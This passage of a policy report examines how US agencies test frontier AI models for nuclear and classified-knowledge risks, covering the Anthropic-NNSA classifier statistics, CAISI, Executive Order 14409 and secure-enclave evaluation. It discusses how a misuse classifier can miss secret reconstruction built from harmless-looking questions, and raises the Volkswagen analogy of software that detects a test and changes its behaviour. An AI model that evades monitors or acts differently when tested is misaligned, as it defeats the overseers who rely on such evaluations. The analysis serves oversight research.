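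This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the list can contain only what NNSA can share. If a sign would itself reveal a secret, officials have to omit it or describe it more vaguely, and the classifier may then miss conversations that a cleared expert would recognize at once. Only NNSA can judge how much its staff had to leave out.

The test also depended on the list it was supposed to check, because NNSA's knowledge shaped the indicators, the example prompts and the final check on the labels. A high score therefore shows that Anthropic's engineers turned NNSA's idea of a worrying conversation into software, but not that NNSA had thought of every kind. Repeatedly correcting a classifier on similar prompts may also make it better at those prompts than at new ones. Anthropic called the results preliminary and did not report whether the final figures came from prompts it had set aside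 for testing.

### Working back from the published percentages

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no benign prompts. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. An Anthropic spokesperson said the test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic did not publish how many were harmful, but its percentages are enough to estimate the number.

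Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. It missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

h × 5.2% = 3.8%, so h ≈ 73%

Because the published figures are rounded, the true share of harmful prompts could be from about 71 to 75 percent. If there were about 300 prompts, 73 percent would mean about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones. The classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful prompts.

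The unusual mix makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret. A classifier that called every prompt harmful would have scored 73 percent on this test. If only one prompt in a hundred had been harmful, Anthropic's classifier would have scored 99.9 percent with the same detection rate. The detection and false-positive rates are more informative than the 96 percent in the headlines, but they are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2 percent as benign conversations that the tool had labelled harmful, and was later corrected.

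With 219 harmful prompts, the statistical margin of error puts the detection rate between roughly 91 and 97 percent. The claim of no false positives is much weaker, because the test included only about 80 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of benign prompts would still get through 80 of them without an error about 5 percent of the time, so the test can't rule out a false-positive rate that high at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

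### Why rare harm makes false alarms matter

A false-positive rate of 3.7 percent would have meant three false alarms in the test, but it would matter far more in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. If Claude's users had a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of those. The number of innocent users it flagged would depend almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

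| False-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are truly harmful | Benign prompts needed, with no errors, to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 30,000 |

At the highest false-positive rate consistent with the test, a reviewer would read about 390 flagged conversations for each harmful one. At the lowest rate in the table, nearly half of the flagged conversations would be harmful. Anthropic's result is compatible with all three rows, and the company would have needed to test thousands more benign prompts to tell them apart.

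The real rate may well be far below 3.7 percent, which is only an upper limit. Most of what people ask Claude has nothing to do with nuclear physics, so it should be easy to classify as harmless. Anthropic could also easily generate another 30,000 benign prompts. Getting someone at NNSA to confirm the labels would be harder, although nobody would need a clearance to label an obviously harmless question about radiotherapy.

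These calculations also assume that the test prompts resemble real conversations, which adding more prompts would not ensure. Anthropic wrote that its synthetic data provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, whereas real traffic was "more complex and surprising". A classifier can be nearly perfect on clear examples but much worse on the ambiguous ones that take up most of a reviewer's time.

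### The classifier on real traffic

Anthropic deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic but did not say what percentage. Partial coverage limits how many harmful conversations the classifier can catch. If it covered a tenth of all conversations, for example, it would catch only about 9.5 percent of the harmful ones, even if it performed as well as in the test.

The classifier soon produced false positives. After events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic had written that the test's result of zero false positives suggested the system "would not flag legitimate" educational, medical or research discussions. Conversations about current events are a slightly different category, but the episode shows that the result depended on which prompts were in the test.

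Anthropic caught these mistakes with another tool, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With this extra context, it correctly identified the conversations as discussions of the news. A second step like this can make a filter with many false alarms practical. In the example of a million conversations, if it cleared 99 percent of the 37,000 false alarms and kept every harmful conversation, reviewers would be left with about 465 conversations, 95 of them harmful. But it could also clear a harmful conversation by mistake, and Anthropic published no error rate for the two steps combined.

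The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who were carrying out routine tests and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because nobody had written those prompts with the classifier in mind. However, the red-teamers used deliberately concerning prompts, and a person with something to hide would probably write more carefully. Anthropic also did not report how many of the red-teamers' prompts the classifier missed.

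Anthropic concluded that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic. It can't easily measure how well, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations there were. Reviewers can count false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but to count misses they would have to read a large sample of the unflagged ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5.2 percent of those, as in the test, they would have to read about 190,000 unflagged conversations to expect to find one miss.

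### Spotting a question and working out a secret

None of these figures measure whether Claude can reconstruct classified information. The classifier's 94.8 percent detection rate on the synthetic exchanges would be the same whether the model behind it knew no physics or could reconstruct many secrets.

The classifier could perform well and still miss the conversations that matter most for reconstruction. Someone who openly asks for help with a weapon is relatively easy to spot, but every fact in a reconstruction may look harmless. NNSA's list might include signs that help detect reconstruction, but the published test does not separate these cases from more obvious ones.

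NNSA's red-teaming is the part of the partnership that could show whether Claude can reconstruct classified knowledge from public information. It had the right examiners and a suitable place to work. The public knows which models the examiners tested and for roughly how long, but not how many questions they asked, how they scored the answers, or whether they compared Claude with a person using a search engine.

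### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

In the WIRED magazine article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether Anthropic's approach would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's summary, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theater. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

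She is right that the classifier's success is not evidence of a danger. A filter that catches 94.8 percent of harmful requests may be blocking answers that the model couldn't have given anyway. Her argument also reveals an ambiguity in the red-teaming. If NNSA's experts got nothing dangerous out of Claude, its safeguards may have held, it may have had no relevant knowledge, or the experts may not have asked the right questions. These explanations have very different implications for the next model, and only someone who has seen the tests can begin to choose between them.

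The rest of her argument goes too far because she assumes that a model can't work out a secret it has never seen. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a weapon from unclassified sources, and GPT-3.5 could name a famous city that its extra training text had described only by distances and directions. Whether Claude could work out a nuclear secret is an empirical question that an inventory of its training data wouldn't settle.

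The classifier could be useful even if Claude knew no secrets. A conversation can reveal what a user is trying to do even when the model's answers are worthless, and a model that only collects and explains public material might still save the user time.

The partners had given their reasons for the work before this criticism appeared. In 2024 Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at NNSA, told Axios that there was a national security imperative to test AI's ability to produce outputs that "could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, argued that the government had expertise the industry lacked. Both were justifying a test of whether the risk exists, which can be worthwhile even if it finds nothing. Neither of them addressed Khlaaf's question about what Claude knows. The best available answer is in the findings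 that the partners chose not to publish.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "safeguards". Anthropic uses it for its systems that detect misuse of Claude. In nuclear policy it has a narrower meaning, which the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines as deterring the spread of weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. A classifier can flag the text of a conversation but can't detect whether anyone has uranium, so a flag could at most help investigators decide where to look.

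### The break with Anthropic in 2026

When the partnership became public, Axios wondered whether such testing would survive the change from the Biden to the Trump administration. The testing continued for a year. Anthropic later listed the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department, along with the introduction of Claude at the Livermore laboratory, and hoped to expand the relationship. An unrelated dispute with the Pentagon interrupted the testing. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

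NNSA complied within days. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that NNSA had told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's AI and had issued "stop-work" orders to the company. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). NNSA's instructions were broad enough to cover the testing of Claude, although neither the court nor the spokesperson mentioned it.

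The public could still use Claude after the order, so the order did not change any risk that Claude might help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Yet the government had told the people best able to assess that risk to pause. An agency that distrusts a supplier has good reason to remove the supplier's software from its own offices, but it can do that and still test the software. Anthropic could keep running the classifier on its own service without NNSA's computers, but it would need NNSA's help to update the indicators or confirm the labels on new prompts.

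Court rulings soon made it possible for the work to resume. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) that barred agencies from enforcing the president's directive and restored the earlier status quo while the case continued. On August 27, she ruled that the directive was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, eight agencies outside the Pentagon, including the Energy Department, had unlawfully ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products.

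A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that this case concerned a different rule and that the decision lets the Pentagon bar Anthropic's products from Defense Department work. The decision does not revive the order that NNSA had followed.

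It is unclear whether NNSA has resumed testing Claude. The August ruling removed an unlawful reason for stopping, but agencies may still lawfully end their dealings with Anthropic, and NNSA is not required to test any company's model. At least some classified cooperation continued during the dispute. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies had worked with the company to test sensitive government computer systems.

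The episode exposed a weakness of voluntary arrangements, since NNSA and Anthropic could cooperate only while both wanted to and the White House allowed it. If testing stopped in March and never resumed, Anthropic's newer models have not been tested this way, and outsiders would have no way to know.

### NNSA's money and a proposed duty to test

The work also depends on NNSA having enough computing power and staff time. The Department of Energy says on its *AI* page that it leads, through NNSA, the government's evaluation of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. But the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes NNSA's AI infrastructure as too limited to evaluate models rapidly for nuclear security threats. The fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems, is investing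 $28.372 million in NNSA.

Only part of that sum is for AI testing, because it covers three projects. One automates the mapping of wildfires near nuclear sites, and another moves a tool for radiological emergencies to the cloud. The third pays for infrastructure to build, deploy and test AI models, including models for NNSA's own use. The fund does not list a separate amount for this third project. The investment began in December 2025, and NNSA has committed about $7.8 million so far.

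Congress has also restricted others' use of NNSA's resources for AI work. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in a database of AI laws, outside bodies may use these resources for a lasting national security AI program only if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with the nuclear missions of the facilities involved. NNSA therefore can't easily run a large AI program for others on its existing budget.

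In July 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, introduced a bill intended to make the testing permanent enough to continue through a dispute. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct NNSA to set up an evaluation program. It began in the House science committee, according to Exchange Monitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

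The program would last seven years and use the Energy Department's national laboratories. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), it would cover only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, and would require them to provide secure access and technical information. This requirement is the main difference from the arrangement with Anthropic, which either side could leave. The department would report to Congress within a year, then annually, on the capabilities and risks it had observed.

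The bill comes closer to addressing reconstruction than the classifier test does. Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes generating Restricted Data, helping someone unlawfully develop a weapon, loss of control of nuclear facilities, and scheming behavior related to those facilities. Zhang and Henderson argued that a model's output could be Restricted Data under existing law. The bill's sponsors evidently agree, but an unpassed bill doesn't settle how a court would read the 1954 Act.

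A count of such incidents would still combine leaks the model recited with information it reconstructed. To tell Congress how many there were of each, the laboratories would need access to the training data as well as the model. The requirement to supply "technical information" might give them that access, but developers guard their training data closely, and the bill includes protections for their trade secrets.

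Testing only the largest developers leaves out smaller ones whose models may be nearly as capable. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that many smaller models learn from the answers of the large ones, so testing the leading models would in effect test the rest. This is plausible for knowledge that the smaller model copies, but much less convincing for safeguards, because a company can copy a leading model's answers without copying the filters around it. A smaller developer may also have trained its model on documents that the leading company never used, so a test of the leading model may not show what the smaller one can infer.

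## Government agreements and classified benchmarks for AI models

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, the main contact for AI companies on voluntary testing. It assigned the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and it assigned nuclear and radiological risks to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through NNSA.

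It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 he issued his own memorandum, NSPM-11, on speeding up the use of AI in national security. The report describes the new memorandum but not what happened to the old one. In practice, the agencies have mostly kept their roles. The NSA leads on cyber capabilities and the Energy Department on nuclear risks, while the Commerce Department's office, which the administration turned into CAISI in June 2025, still deals with the companies.

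### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and a spokesperson said they were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced the other three on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

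The agreements allow testing in classified environments, as in NNSA's tests of Claude. Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which are less likely to refuse questions they could answer. Testing these versions in a classified environment would avoid the main weaknesses of OpenAI's nuclear question sets.

It is unknown whether CAISI has run such a test. NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of evaluations done in classified settings or mention access to training data. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the newer agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

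Officials from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. Need-to-know rules mean that a test of reconstruction would require different graders, and a group like this could help CAISI find them. NIST describes the taskforce in one sentence and reports none of its findings.

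CAISI's mandate is narrower than the agreements. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the office's page under its new name, CAISI is responsible for "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to coordinate with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. So when a test involves secrets, CAISI is more likely to arrange access to the model than to grade the answers.

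CAISI also has little money. Its funding this year is about $15 million, according to Transformer, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year $10 million loan. No company or agency is legally required to act on its findings. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which would put the government's main model testers in the same department as the people who know the nuclear secrets.

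### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA the deciding role for one kind of AI capability. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to new models.

The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting several other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify. Developers and researchers may see the assessments "as appropriate". The sentence giving the director the decision on models comes right after that phrase, and at least one senator has read it as also letting the director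 decide who sees the assessments.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials may therefore see a model well over a month before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly proposed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

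Section 3 gives officials no power to require a license or permit before a company releases a model. But this limit applies only to Section 3, and the government has other powers. Forlini (2026) recounts in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. A company that declines a voluntary test knows this could happen to its own model. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

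The Congressional Research Service says the order could fall short if major developers don't take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money for the work. The service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The danger would be greater for a test of reconstruction, because its records would show which secrets a foreign government could work out for itself.

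The research service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data. In such a test, their answers could help officials find out whether a model inferred a secret or was trained on text that contained it.

### Secrets outside the cyber benchmark

A model can be good at reconstruction without being good at hacking. Suppose a model can use hotel bookings and officials' diaries to work out where two governments will hold secret talks, but can't break into a computer. The model would fall below the order's cyber threshold, so the NSA director would have no reason to designate it, and section 3 would not give officials early access to it.

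Hacking and reconstructing classified knowledge can overlap, as when a model finds a software flaw that the NSA already knows about and keeps secret. But the model would usually have found the flaw by examining the software, which a cyber benchmark would record as hacking skill. The score would be little evidence of whether the model could combine scattered facts about a weapons program or a diplomatic plan.

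No public government document appears to list reconstructing secrets among the things officials test. The order doesn't mention it, and neither do NIST's descriptions of CAISI's agreements and mandate. The ATOMIC Act would require reports on models that generate Restricted Data, but Congress has not passed it. NNSA might have tested reconstruction when it questioned Claude about nuclear risks. Officials may also be testing it in secret.

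The published record assigns subjects to the three main American testers as follows.

| Tester | Subjects in public documents | Source of secret answers | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, foreign models | Other agencies | Assessments of Chinese models, draft guidance |
| NSA | Advanced cyber capabilities | Its own staff | The order, but not the benchmark or threshold |
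| NNSA | Nuclear and radiological risks | Its own staff | Test figures for a content classifier |

### The halt on CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's account of the story. The instruction came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

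Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a June 30 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes the full text. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's role and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

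CAISI has since published some of its work. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released after the halt, as well as joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute. In November, however, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the office had stopped publishing its research. Both accounts can be true if the halt mainly affects reports on American models. In that case, Budd has got much of what he wanted on Chinese models, but the public learns less about American models, which far more Americans use.

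NIST has also published a draft guide to measuring uplift, the difference that AI access makes to what people can do, and is taking comments until February 22, 2027. The guide could help classified testing too, because comparing people with and without a model takes much the same statistics whether or not the answers are secret. Outside experts can therefore improve the method without seeing the questions.

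The office has changed its name and leaders several times. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*. CAISI then took a new name, abbreviated as CAISSI. The office still had no permanent leader in November.

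The White House has taken closer control of CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) described a request for CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

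A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give CAISI's experts more influence than they had over the Anthropic decision, but it also makes it easier for officials with a political interest in a result to decide whether anyone outside the government sees it.

### The August framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*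 reported that it was still unpublished on September 10, and no public version appears to have come out since.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology. They reportedly asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a model. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a briefing in Washington on August 4, according to Forlini. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

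Critics on both the left and the right objected to the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the framework published, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Critics also warned that the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

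The order requires officials to classify the benchmarking process, but it doesn't require them to keep the framework secret, which is a reason to treat the two differently. The framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against dishonest insiders. Most of those rules could be published without revealing any test questions. A developer could then find out what it was agreeing to, and a small company could check whether the government was offering it the same terms as OpenAI.

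Some details might still need protection, such as exactly how officials store a model they consider dangerous, because they could help a thief steal it. Officials could black out those passages, as they do in other documents. The case for withholding the entire framework is much weaker, and the White House has not publicly explained its decision.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. It also has closer links to its country's intelligence services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would also work with the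 defense ministry's science laboratory.

These links help the institute reach people who know British secrets and perhaps some American ones. For example, the United States shares certain nuclear weapons information with Britain under a 1958 agreement. But a director's former job doesn't give the rest of the staff clearances or a need to know, and the institute would still have to persuade the agency that holds a secret to help write the test. Its public partnerships show that it could arrange a test of reconstruction, but they aren't evidence that it has done so.

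The institute's results are easier to find than CAISI's. Transformer notes that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, and takes this as a sign that the British testers are more effective. That may be true, but the reports came out around the time of the publication halt or after it, so CAISI may have found flaws and kept them inside the government.

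The two bodies have an agreement to share research and testing. City AM, a London business newspaper, has reported that the US asked to test models first. Executive Order 14409 similarly offers the US government access to the models it covers before any other trusted partner. In August, Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would count as trusted partners.

The United States has a plausible reason to want to be the first to test a model that might reconstruct secrets. If the model produced an American secret during a British test, foreign officials would see it before the agency responsible for protecting it. A British agency would have the same worry about a test in Washington. But if American testing took most of the time before a release, the British institute might not have enough time for a proper test, and the public would lose one of the few independent checks on the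 American results.

The cryptography findings of December 2026 showed the value of involving a second government. Ollie Whitehouse, the British official who vouched for them, could draw on classified expertise and did not work for the NSA or the companies that made the findings. But Britain was not obliged to comment and might not do so next time.

### Who checks a secret result

Officials have good reasons to keep test questions secret. According to Campus Technology, a detailed public benchmark for hacking could show attackers how to improve their own systems. A published reconstruction test would reveal even more, because its answer key consists of classified information.

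Secrecy also hides mistakes. An official might set the threshold too high or mark a correct answer wrong. Researchers often find errors like these in open benchmarks after publication, but in a classified benchmark, perhaps only the people who made it can notice them.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticizes Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside body with the right expertise checking the decision. Liu argues that this concentration of authority weakens the framework's credibility.

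The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, so it may also want to keep a model's discovery for its own use or stop others from making it. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. The discussions had been going on since the summer, and the participants kept them secret for months. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. They may have been right to ask for a pause, but hardly anyone outside could examine the evidence while the government was deciding.

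Congress could examine a classified benchmark in private, since its members don't need security clearances to read classified information and its committees can hold closed hearings. But the committees have few people who could find a statistical error in a benchmark, and their oversight depends largely on what agencies choose to tell them. A report that a model "passed", with no further detail, would be of little use to them.

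Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in outside assessors who already hold clearances. They would come from federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit organizations that do long-term technical work for the government. Her examples include centers at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. These centers have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorize cloud computing services.

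She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would help with the complaints about favoritism without revealing anything about the benchmark. A power company could see which qualifications it needed for early access to a model, and a rejected applicant could ask which one it lacked.

The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Liu considers the assessors' existing relationships with the NSA and other agencies an advantage because the agencies already trust them. But an organization that relies on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to tell a Defense Department agency that its benchmark is flawed. Assessors with the same background may also share the agency's assumptions.

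A second check would be much less valuable if the assessor shared the NSA's assumptions. Suppose the NSA made a serious error in 10 percent of its evaluations, and an assessor would normally catch 80 percent of those errors. Only 2 percent of evaluations would then have an uncaught error. If half the errors came from shared assumptions that the assessor never questioned, the figure would be 6 percent. Assessors would therefore be more useful if they could challenge the questions and the threshold as well as repeat the marking.

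Liu acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources, but she thinks it would be manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. She doesn't estimate how many days or how much money it would take. Time could be the larger problem, since the government has at most 30 days with a model before the developer plans to release it to partners. If an assessor needed ten of those days, the agencies would lose a third of their testing time unless they could test the model while the assessor worked.

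Reconstruction tests in particular have a further drawback, because every additional assessor who sees the answer key could leak it. Officials could reduce this risk by giving each assessor only part of the key, but assessors would then find it harder to spot problems with the test as a whole. CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined, which develops technical ways to test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

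For nuclear secrets, the proposal would need different assessors from the ones Liu names, because few people outside the weapons program can recognize a correct answer. The Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories could, and they are also federally funded research and development centers. But they do their weapons work for NNSA, the agency whose tests they would be checking. The Nth Country Experiment had a similar conflict of interest.

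## Testing with both the questions and the model kept secret

NNSA needed a copy of Claude on a government-approved system to test it on secret subjects. Most outside evaluators have less influence than a nuclear weapons agency, and developers don't want to hand over their models. The evaluators also don't want to show developers their questions. Engineers are now trying to keep both the model and the questions secret by running them together in a secure enclave, which is isolated computing hardware that hides data even from the machine's operator.

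### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem using sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, the two have a mutual privacy problem if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

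In words, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, and the owner needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

The model's owner wants to keep its weights secret, since they can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. The owner also wants to protect the model's internal design, its training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards, which could help someone get around them. Most of this information would help evaluators. They want to know exactly which version they tested, because a developer could release a different one, and they also want a version without safeguards.

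Knowing what a model was trained on helps an evaluator judge whether an answer came from reasoning. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that people have posted many TikZ animals online and the model may have trained on them.

Evaluators mainly want to protect their questions, because the questions could end up in later training data and because questions about national security may themselves be dangerous. They may also want to hide how they score the answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that detected an official emissions test and changed how the engine behaved. They doubt that Volkswagen could have written the software without knowing the test procedure in such detail.

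A developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and protecting whatever it learns about the model, but it doesn't usually need to read the questions. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the test, which reveals the questions.

### Why existing methods favor the developer

Outside evaluators usually send their questions to servers that the developer runs, so the developer can record everything. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep any data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, since these tests are voluntary and a developer can refuse to take part if it dislikes the terms.

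Several proposed improvements would still let the model's owner see the test. One would let evaluators run many kinds of tests on a private model, but the owner would have to read and approve all their code. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The published versions protect the model but assume that its owner can see the whole test. With an ordinary benchmark, the risk is that later scores will be inflated, but a classified question would be compromised as soon as an uncleared engineer read it.

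The two sides could instead use a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues think this may be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control. If the questions are classified, the intermediary would also need a security clearance.

Less secrecy has advantages in testing. Outsiders can find a bad question only if they can read it, and a developer that knows the evaluator's plan can help. After the group now called METR audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can help by telling evaluators more about the model. They accept that evaluators may still waste time rediscovering things the developer knows, but think the evaluators' independence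 may be worth it. Their answer on bad questions is weaker. They suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, but accreditation wouldn't show whether a particular question was wrong.

### How an enclave test works

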